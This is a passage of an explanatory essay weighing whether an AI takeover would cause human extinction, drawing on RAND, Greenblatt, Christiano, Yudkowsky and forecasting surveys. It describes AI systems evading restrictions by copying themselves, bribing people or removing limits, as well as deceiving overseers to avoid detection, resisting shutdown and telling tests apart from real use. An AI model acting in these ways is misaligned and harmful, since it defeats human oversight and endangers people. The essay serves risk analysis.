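At 2% growth a year, energy use doubles every 35 years, so nine doublings take more than three centuries, or over ten human generations. If industry doubled every year, the same growth would take nine years, and if it doubled every month, nine months. A system that started with 100 gigawatts instead of humanity's whole supply would need about 17 doublings to reach the same level, which would take about 17 years at the yearly rate or 17 months at the monthly rate.

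The oceans would delay the warming. Extra heat equal to a tenth of absorbed sunlight would warm the top 100 metres of the sea by at most about 2.5°C in the first year. Warming that layer by 20°C in three months would take roughly three times the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which is five more doublings. MIRI's "few months" therefore requires industry to double every week or two. Bacteria double much faster, so physics doesn't rule it out, but human factories usually take years to build. With yearly doublings, the Earth would still become uninhabitable, but people would have more than a decade to respond.

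The calculation also assumes that the energy is new to the Earth's surface, coming from nuclear fusion or collectors in space, for example. Solar panels on the ground mostly capture light that would have become heat anyway. Industry powered by such panels would be more likely to starve people by shading their crops than to overheat them.

### Whether nearly any goal would end this way

A system would build on this scale only if its goal rewarded endless growth. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson examine the broader hypothesis that virtually any goal leads to human extinction if a system pursues it to the extreme. They call this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a school that is paid for test scores may teach little except what is on the test.

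Their argument for the hypothesis has four steps:

1. People can't specify perfectly what they value, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in physical terms.
2. A flawed goal gives a system reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can modify almost anything or take it apart for resources.
3. Enough disruption kills people, who depend on those surroundings.
4. Restrictions on the system fail if it is powerful enough.

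To illustrate the last step, they imagine a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could offer someone a reward for carrying out its plans, copy itself to a nearby computer, or rub out the chalk.

Kovarik and colleagues ask what a formal model would need to test the argument, and derive a condition from each step. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. A model in which the system chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" fails the first condition, because the labels build in a distinction that, according to the argument, is hard to specify. A suitable model must also let the system dismantle almost any part of its environment, include an outcome that represents extinction, and contain at least one of the features that let a system get round restrictions. Its designers must have tried to represent reality. For a proof and not just a simulation, experts must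 also be able to work out the system's best strategy for each goal.

A perfect simulation of the real world would meet every condition except the last. Simple games can meet that one but fail others. For instance, the robot's corridor used to illustrate the power-seeking theorem contains no people who could go extinct. Each condition makes a model more complex, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting them all may be too complex to analyze rigorously. Experiments might require ever more powerful AI, which would increase the risk if the hypothesis is true. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI may be invisible to current scientific methods whether or not the danger is real, though researchers might still learn something by studying parts of the problem separately.

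This weakens the objection that nobody has proved the danger, but it doesn't make extinction any more likely. The hypothesis concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation, so it leaves open how much optimisation would be needed and whether any real system could reach that level. The word "virtually" also leaves room for exceptions, and a goal that included even a slight concern for human survival might be one.

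### What it would cost to spare people

Premise 5 holds that nothing will lead the system to spare humans. The main argument against it is that sparing them would be very cheap. If the Earth has radius R and lies at a distance d from the Sun, it intercepts a share of the Sun's output equal to

R² / (4d²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. People need far less than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, although growing their food takes a good deal more.

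The larger loss is delay, because a system that kept the Earth livable would have to limit its industry there and build more in space. The limit needn't be strict. The system could use 60 times as much energy as humanity does now, and its waste heat would equal 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet by only about 0.6°C before feedbacks. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the system by more like a month than a year, and that killing people would increase its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion.

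Ryan Greenblatt reaches similar figures in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He expects a delay of probably less than a month and a loss of well under a billionth of everything the system could eventually use. The fraction is so small because the system would have a very long future. A month is about one part in 120 billion of ten billion years.

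A tiny share of an AI's resources can still be a large amount. Suppose a system values each living person at 1 and each star it can use at 1,000. All eight billion people are worth eight million stars to it. If sparing them means giving up one galaxy of a hundred billion stars, the system will let them die, even if that galaxy is only a billionth of what it can reach. The small size of the share therefore matters only if the system's other goals become easier to satisfy as it gains resources, or if it sets aside a share of its resources for each thing it values. People often behave in both ways, but nobody knows whether an AGI would.

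### Whether a system would care slightly

Yudkowsky responds to the argument that a superintelligence would spare the Earth because doing so would take so little of its resources. He gives the example of Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of about $170 billion. The Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of that fortune. Arnault would hardly notice the loss of $77, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks for it. Similarly, Yudkowsky argues, a superintelligence building a Dyson sphere would leave a hole for the Earth's sunlight only if it had a reason to want one, however small the hole.

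The comparison with Arnault counters the view that the solar system's size is enough to keep people safe. It doesn't show that an AI would have no reason to spare them, and Yudkowsky doesn't intend it to. He says almost everything depends on whether Arnault wants to spend the money.

Christiano thinks an AGI might well want to prevent human extinction. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people would spend more than that on many aims, including preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AGI's preferences to be similarly messy, and sees many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that built it. Training also gives models human writing to imitate and rewards them for treating people well. A counterargument is that humans are the only example of a mind with such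 preferences and, unlike an AGI, they evolved by living with one another.

On a podcast (*Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*), Yudkowsky accepts that a system would need to care only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare humanity. But he thinks instilling a tiny amount of the right kind of care is as hard as instilling complete care. He compares it to writing a computer system that runs Windows 11 only a small part of the time, which would still require programmers to write all of Windows 11.

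This is a fair reply to someone who expects developers to instil care deliberately, but Christiano claims that care may arise by accident, as human concern for animals did through evolution. Soares and Yudkowsky answer in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, that accidental care would probably be of the wrong kind. Humans who love nature might still edit out the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AGI that liked humans might similarly edit humans. It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

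Only some of these examples end in extinction. The supplement also describes an AGI that locks people into the values of the 2020s, and one that builds them a small world where cruel wishes come true along with kind ones. Both outcomes would be terrible, but people would survive. An AGI would need to care about people in a much more precise way to give humanity a good future than to keep some people alive, so an argument that the first kind of care is unlikely proves less about the second.

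Soares's view is closer to Christiano's than the title of his essay suggests. He wrote the essay to explain why a completely indifferent system would kill everyone, but in the discussion below it he says an AGI is moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like humans. He expects such a system to replace people with an improved copy, which he counts as killing them.

### Payment from elsewhere

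A system that didn't care about people might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. It might expect to meet aliens who would trade something for living humans. A stranger suggestion is that the reward could come from trade between parties that never meet but can predict each other's behaviour. For example, a civilisation that had kept control of its AI could run simulations in which an AI believes it has defeated its makers, and reward it if it treats them well. A real AGI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation might spare people to get the reward.

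Soares argues against this hope in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. In his exchange with Christiano, he grants that an AGI might plausibly store human brain states and sell them to aliens, but says this isn't what people have in mind when they ask why an AI wouldn't leave them alone. The suggestion also depends on whether distant civilisations exist, what they want and whether the AGI takes such bargains seriously. It deserves some weight because sparing people would take so few resources, but there is no way to check any of these assumptions.

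### Estimates of survival after a takeover

Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. He thinks an AI system could kill people for their resources out of pure indifference, but he considers three other causes more likely. Rival AI systems might wreck the Earth in a race or war with one another, a weak system might kill people because it had no safer way to win, or a system might have some preference that conflicts with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth into a data centre.

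Greenblatt estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years because of the takeover, and doesn't count people who choose to live on as digital copies. His estimate for extinction has three parts:

| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
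| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| A system that actively wants to kill or drastically alter people | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | 5% |

The first figure depends on how likely it is that a system has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, which Greenblatt puts at 85%. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. An impatient system might refuse to wait even a month, AI systems in competition might be unable to afford it, or a system might simply never get round to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations. That leaves

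0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. He raises the chance of survival a little further because the motive might be strong, or because the system might not want to expand quickly. Even when many people die in the expansion, he thinks some would often survive.

The result depends heavily on the 85%. A commenter who shares Greenblatt's general approach puts the chance that an AGI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, with most of that coming from considerations about aliens. Using 12% instead of 85% lowers the 68% to about 10%. One person's estimate can also change substantially, as when a commenter on Soares's essay first gave a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people and later lowered it to about 20%.

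Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with all these figures. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another supplement to their book, they call AI killing everyone "overwhelmingly more likely." They compare the book's title to a warning shouted at a friend who is about to drink poison. The friend might survive through some medical miracle, but nobody would mention that in the warning.

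No AI takeover has happened, so none of these numbers is based on data about takeovers. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative. The estimates are most useful for showing that the disagreement is mainly about whether training would leave an AGI with a slight concern for people.

### Living alongside more powerful species

Another argument for human survival is that species with conflicting interests usually coexist. Some benefit each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves catch rodents more easily near the monkeys. Humans could wipe out bees but have good reason to protect them because they pollinate plants. Other species mostly avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, and humans ignore most of the plankton in the sea. If contact between species rarely leads to extinction,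 contact between humans and AGI might rarely lead to it too. Greater ability wouldn't necessarily change this, because it would make it easier for an AGI to avoid people as well as to kill them.

The sample is biased, however, because it includes only species that have survived contact with humans. The peaceful cases also depend on conditions that might not hold for an AGI. Bees are safe partly because people have no cheap replacement for them, whereas a superintelligence could probably build something better than a human for most purposes. Plankton can survive human indifference because people leave most of the ocean largely unchanged. Rainforest species have fared worse under the same indifference because people wanted the land. The comparison is more reassuring about an AGI that uses few resources, or one too weak to be sure of winning a conflict, than about one whose industry doubles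 every month.

### Whether trade would protect people

Some optimists expect people to survive by making themselves useful. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle popularized by the economist David Ricardo that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AGI can write 1,000 programs or clean ten rooms, while a person can write one program or clean two rooms. For each room it cleans, the AGI gives up writing 100 programs. If the person cleans two rooms in exchange for 20 programs, the AGI ends up with 180 more programs than if it had cleaned them itself, and the person gets 20 programs for an hour's work instead of one.

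Both sides gain compared with not trading. But the AGI may also be able to take the land and energy that keep the person alive. If these could run a robot that cleans ten rooms an hour, the AGI would do better to take them and build the robot than to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that the principle predicts mutual gains only under certain conditions. A party that can force others to work, or take what they own, does not need to pay them. European colonists traded extensively with Native Americans and still took much of their land.

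Even without force, the gains from trade might be too small for humans to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage that covers a worker's needs. MIRI uses the example of horses. Once people had cars, they stopped trading with horses and turned the surplus animals into glue. Horses had been useful for thousands of years, and their numbers had grown along with human technology, but this did not protect them once something cheaper could do the work.

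The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks humans are in a better position than horses. He argues in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* that people and AI systems are far from perfect substitutes, so the two can specialise in different work and trade. In *What About The Horses?* (2025), he returns to the objection that horses must have kept some comparative advantage over engines, yet their population still collapsed. He accepts that his forecast of continued work for humans is plausible and fits history but is not a mathematical deduction.

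His argument applies best to an economy where people own the AI systems or the law protects human property. An AI takeover would remove those protections. Trade might then keep people alive, but only while the AGI still needed them to run power stations and make chips.

### Survival without control

Even the more hopeful estimates describe a future most people would want to avoid. Greenblatt points out that a very slight motive to keep people alive might not extend to the rest of the planet. The system could house humanity in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, or scan people's brains and keep them only as software, which might use a trillionth of its resources. Survivors would have no lasting say over what happened to them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of life a "terrarium" and would regard it as a tragedy on a cosmic scale even if the people inside were happy.

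Christiano and Greenblatt both think an AI takeover would be disastrous even if it didn't kill everyone, so the dispute over premise 5 has little effect on how hard they think people should work to prevent one. Soares says he has thought little about whether humanity would keep a small part of the universe, because he cares much more about losing the rest.

A commenter on Soares's essay objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter thought the evidence supported something closer to an even chance of death, and compared telling people that death is nearly certain to telling them that missing an emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone and said he expects people to die in the ordinary sense of the word.

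An AI takeover can be much more likely than human extinction from one. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a takeover in which humanity loses control of its future, and who accepts Greenblatt's figure for extinction, should expect only a 5% chance that humanity dies out from a takeover.

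## Whether human numbers, dispersal and adaptability would prevent extinction

About eight billion people live on Earth, in almost every climate. An AGI that tried to kill them all might fail because there are too many people in too many places. It could defeat every government and army and still leave survivors who might rebuild. In that case, Premise 4 would hold for a takeover but not for extinction.

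### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

The most direct test of this idea is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The report began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis.

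Vermeer explains the method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an essay for Scientific American. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change, three dangers that people often regard as existential.

They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, which would be the worst disaster in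 history but could leave nearly three billion survivors. Another group of modellers expects less soot and a milder outcome.

Disease was harder to dismiss. Vermeer considers a hypothetical pathogen that kills 99.99% of people:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 survivors.

He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Each further nine in the death rate divides the number of survivors by ten, so the rate would have to reach 99.9999% to leave only 8,000 people. But the survivors would be scattered, so they would be worse off than their total number suggests. At a death rate of 99.99%, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor on average, who might struggle to find anyone else. Communities that had isolated themselves in time would do much better because they would still be intact.

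The RAND team saw those isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction by disease. The team couldn't determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report's conclusions.

The clearest threat was a form of climate change. Vermeer expects people to survive ordinary warming, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and says it could falsify the report's hypothesis. The researchers were unsure what AI would contribute, so the scenario is stronger evidence against the idea that humans are too dispersed to die out than it is for AI as the cause.

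### Four capabilities and sustained intent

Vermeer concludes that none of these extinction scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

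The team expects an attempt to fail if any of the four capabilities is missing. The last is especially demanding because the power supply and other infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, and the AI would still have to deal with the survivors. Even so, Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

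RAND's findings support the distinction between outcomes and environmental change, although RAND didn't set out to compare them. Nuclear winter, a natural plague and ordinary warming would each leave survivors if they ran their course. Extinction becomes possible when an actor keeps working towards it, hiding what it is doing and responding to the people who escape. In the climate scenario, warming would make the Earth uninhabitable only if an actor pursued it deliberately and kept others from stopping it.

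The finding about intent applies only to the three hazards that RAND examined. Waste heat from rapidly growing industry, for example, could kill people even if no system had human extinction as an objective. A system that did have this objective could be pursuing it as a means to some other goal.

The RAND report also allows that an actor could combine several methods. The actor would then need less from each, and the survivors of one catastrophe would be far more vulnerable to the next.

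### A toy model of refuges

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much difference repeated attacks make. Suppose people live in 1,000 separate refuges, and each has a 1% chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuge survives n rounds is

1 − (1 − 0.01ⁿ)¹⁰⁰⁰.

| Rounds | Average number of refuges left | Chance that any refuge is left |
|---|---|---|
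| 1 | 10 | 99.996% |
| 2 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 3 | 0.001 | about 0.1% |

Dispersal almost guarantees survivors after one round and offers very little protection against three.

The model's assumptions all favour the attacker, who finds every refuge in every round and never runs short of means, while defenders learn nothing and survivors establish no new refuges. If each search instead misses one refuge in ten at random, the chance that any refuge survives three rounds rises to 73%, though it falls to 1.5% after five. If the same hundred refuges stay hidden every time, they survive indefinitely. If defenders learn, so that a refuge's chance of surviving rises from 1% in the first round to 10% in the second and 50% in the third, there is a 39% chance that at least one gets through all three.

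Independence between the refuges, by contrast, favours the defenders. If they all shared a weakness and survived or fell together, the chance of anyone surviving even the first round would be 1%.

Natural disasters also recur, but mass extinctions are tens of millions of years apart, which gives surviving species time to spread again. In the model, about ten refuges survive the first round. If each founded another 99 before the second round, humanity would have as many refuges as it started with. Repeated rounds therefore overcome dispersal only if they come faster than survivors can recover. An asteroid's arrival doesn't depend on how far survivors have recovered, but a system that steered towards extinction could act again while they were still weak.

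### Control before killing

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that RAND had tested the wrong thing, because those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory also objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods that human researchers had thought of.

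The conquest required more force than the Rotterdam death toll suggests. The German army had invaded four days earlier, and the Dutch had good reason to think it could destroy other cities. An AI would need comparable force of its own, or control of someone else's, before a small number of deaths could have the same effect.

The Dutch also surrendered expecting that most of them would live. People who knew that surrender meant death would have more reason to keep fighting, but those who surrender can't be sure what will follow. During the occupation, the Germans murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, and they stopped only because foreign armies defeated them. After an AI takeover, there might be no outside army to stop the killing.

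Taking control would remove several of the obstacles that RAND identified for an AGI. It would have less need to hide, and it could make people run the power stations until robots could replace them. It could also search for refuges without hurry and stop anyone from building more. The Observatory's reply therefore undermines RAND's results as evidence that humanity would survive a takeover.

The reply doesn't show that a takeover would lead to extinction, because control makes killing easier but doesn't provide a motive for it. It also leaves open how an AI would gain control. The Observatory suggests that an AI might manipulate people through the media, or steal money and hire them, but concedes that this is speculative and that calculation could do little to settle the question.

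### Remote survivors

Forecasters repeatedly raised a different objection in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which they debated threats to humanity. They argued that even an AI that defeated every government might have no reason to hunt down remote groups that posed no threat to it. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand belong to peoples who have no contact with the outside world.

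*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, on the website AISafety.info, accepts that many people would probably survive a nuclear war and that an AI might not bother to target remote groups. But it argues that those groups would still face the effects of everything else the AI did. A bomb has a limited blast radius, and antibodies can limit a pandemic, but only the solar system's supply of matter and energy would limit the industrial growth of a superintelligence in uncontested control. The superintelligence might even cool the planet far below freezing, because computers run more efficiently in the cold.

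This answers the forecasters' argument because a change to the whole planet would reach people in the Sahara without anyone having to look for them. In the refuge model, it would affect every refuge at once and continue to do so. The number of refuges would no longer help because they would all share the same weakness.

But the reply relies on several conditions, most of which AISafety.info lists. People would have to build a superintelligence, fail to align or control it, and fail to stop it partway through a takeover. It would also have to lack even slight concern for them, since sparing them would take so few of its resources. The forecasters' argument is more convincing for a weaker system that could cause a single enormous disaster but lacked the industry to change the planet afterwards. The survival of remote groups therefore depends less on their remoteness than on what the AI can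 do after its first success.

### What current systems can do

Current AI systems appear to fall well short of all this. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that current systems pose no immediate risk of escaping human control, but called the likelihood, nature and timing of the future risk uncertain.

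*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, reached the same conclusion, but it cites the Safety Report, so it isn't independent confirmation. It found growing evidence of capabilities that could undermine control and lists studies of systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown. It treats these as evidence about separate components of the danger. A program that can copy itself to another computer still needs someone to power and repair that computer.

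The Safety Report's judgement dates from February 2026, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Later that year, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models. These are relevant to one of RAND's four requirements, access to systems that people depend on, but they fall far short of running an economy without human workers. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

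### Probability estimates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected separate forecasts for extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, and for lesser catastrophes. Its 169 participants included experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Both groups therefore thought most such catastrophes would not cause extinction.

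The forecasts for all causes combined follow the same pattern. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median expert's chance of catastrophe by 2100 as 20% and of extinction as 6%. For superforecasters, the figures are 9% and 1%.

Participants with low estimates stressed how hard it would be to kill billions of people and how fiercely armed states would resist. Those with higher estimates replied that an AGI could develop technologies nobody has yet imagined, or could destroy something people need without meaning to harm them. Many superforecasters also doubted that AI would become so powerful this century. When a follow-up survey asked both groups to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 rose to 1%, and the experts' rose to 6%. The estimates still differed sixfold, so doubts about when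 AGI will arrive can't explain the whole disagreement.

These forecasts have some unusual weaknesses. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other forecasters would say. That encourages careful thought but may also encourage people to keep their forecasts close to the group's. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

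Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so readers can't tell from the answers how many respondents expected survivors. Respondents gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that future AI advances would cause such an outcome. When asked about human inability to control advanced AI causing it, they gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.

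Those answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, and the more specific wording probably brought a vivid scenario to mind. Grace and colleagues warn about such effects and note that AI researchers have no special skill at forecasting. Only 15% of those they contacted took part. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the central concepts of AI safety.

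The newest large set of forecasts is in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament. Its survey, from May and June 2026, asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert sees a 2% chance of this by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Forecasters agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before anything so deadly happened.

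Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a much higher estimate in September 2026, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). That works out at more than 1% a year, roughly 150 times the loosest bound on natural extinction risk derived from humanity's survival record. His reason was that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. He considers the risk from existing models low and worries about future systems that improve themselves, according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. These reasons concern whether people could control a superintelligence and don't address RAND's question of how it would reach the last survivors.

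Christiano gave a more limited warning that month. He expected people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, after which "most people could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Hinton has put the risk at 10–20%, but he told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins make a similar point about Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of extinction from unaligned AI this century, saying that there are no comparable extinctions to learn from.

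| Source of the estimate | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left because of AI, by 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | The same | 0.38% |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
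| Hubinger | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |

Most of the rows describe different events, so a higher number doesn't necessarily mean greater pessimism about extinction. The 2022 experts' medians imply that about a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction. If the same share applied to the 2026 forecast for rapid progress, the 10% risk of catastrophe would become a 2.5% risk of extinction. But the share comes from different forecasters four years earlier. It may also be too low for a world with very capable AI, because an AI that could run factories and power stations without people would be much better placed to follow one disaster with another.

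## Extinction through competition among AI systems, without a plan

Humanity could also die out without any person or AI system intending it. Companies, governments and AI systems might each pursue ordinary goals, such as profit or security, and together produce a world where people can't live. Extinction would resemble the loss of leaf-eating animals when a forest dries into grassland more than a defeat by a chess program.

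The "flash crash" of 2010 was a small case of harm that nobody planned. Trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than a trillion dollars within minutes. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, uses the crash to show that automated systems can do damage for which no single owner is responsible. People reversed the damage afterwards, which might be harder if AI ran most of the economy.

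### Natural selection among AI systems

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that evolution will shape AI systems whatever their makers intend. Natural selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because companies adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and copy the designs that do well.

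Hendrycks expects the systems that spread fastest to be selfish, meaning that their behavior helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI only not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Systems that are deeply embedded in a firm's daily work are also harder to switch off, so more of them will still be running ten years later. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich describe the worry that selection would give AI the same drive for survival, dominance and resources that evolved animals have.

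Hendrycks doubts that the usual reasons animals cooperate would protect people from AI systems. Animals help partners who can repay them and relatives who share their genes. An AI far more capable than people would gain little from their help, and its nearest relatives would be other AI systems.

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that Hendrycks reached an extreme conclusion through verbal arguments, although biology and economics are full of models that could have tested it. Even a very simple model, with invented numbers, is informative. Suppose one AI system in 1,000 cuts legal corners, and corner-cutters gain 5% on the others each time companies update their software. After n updates, the ratio of corner-cutters to the rest is

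(1/999) · 1.05ⁿ,

which reaches one after about 142 updates, or 12 years if companies update monthly.

Suppose inspectors remove 5% of the corner-cutters between updates. The ratio then changes by a factor of 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 each time, so even this modest enforcement slowly eliminates corner-cutting, provided it never stops. But if some corner-cutters hide well enough that inspectors catch them only half as often, their factor is 1.05 × 0.975, or about 1.024, and they eventually take over because inspection has selected for concealment.

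The outcome therefore depends on who does the selecting. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but breeders selected them for tameness. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but argues that these are minimal conditions, which even marginal cases of natural selection meet. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) argues that where people plan which systems to build, even a ruthless market may not favour selfish ones. It agrees with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger. The dispute is largely about whether people would keep control of the selection, which Hendrycks thinks competition would push them to give up.

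### Institutions that stop needing people

People could lose control of their institutions even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work, which gives them a reason to look after people even when nobody demands it.

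In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, and people have money mostly because firms need their work. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police who will obey orders.

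If AI did all this work more cheaply, these reasons would weaken together. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and so have less need to listen to them. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because firms would replace staff to keep up with rivals that already had, and armies would automate in case their enemies did.

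Trying to repair one institution can put more strain on another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, it solves the immediate problem of lost wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of their profits lobbying against limits on it.

Kulveit and colleagues separate relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first can turn into the second if the prices of necessities rise faster than people's incomes. If the economy grew twentyfold while the human share of spending fell from 100% to 10%, people would have twice as much money. But if demand from AI companies also made land and energy five times as expensive, people could afford only 40% as much of them as before.

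The step from poverty to extinction is the least developed part of this account. Kulveit and colleagues say extinction is plausible because human flourishing takes substantial resources. However, keeping a small population alive takes very few. Nothing in a market guarantees food for people who can't pay, so in principle they could starve while output was at a record high. But everyone would die only if no government, wealthy owner or AI system anywhere were both willing and able to support even a few thousand people.

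### Industry without people

Andrew Critch describes a more physical route to extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Companies adopt software that makes good business decisions, and managers find it can do nearly all their work. Automated companies then prefer to deal with one another, because waiting for a human slows them down. Eventually mines, power companies, builders, freight companies and robot factories supply one another in a closed loop that Critch calls the production web.

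For years, the production web also sells people cheap goods, so they have little reason to complain. Its companies pursue a mix of profit, size and market share that their software learned from human managers. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and by the time people realise that the web is harming them, they depend on it for food and power. The web keeps using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can't survive.

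Critch and Russell compare automated industry with an algal bloom, which lives on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poisons other sea life as a by-product. They also describe ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees. People who couldn't eat without automated industry would be in a similar position. Shutting it down could cause famine, and leaving it running could kill them later.

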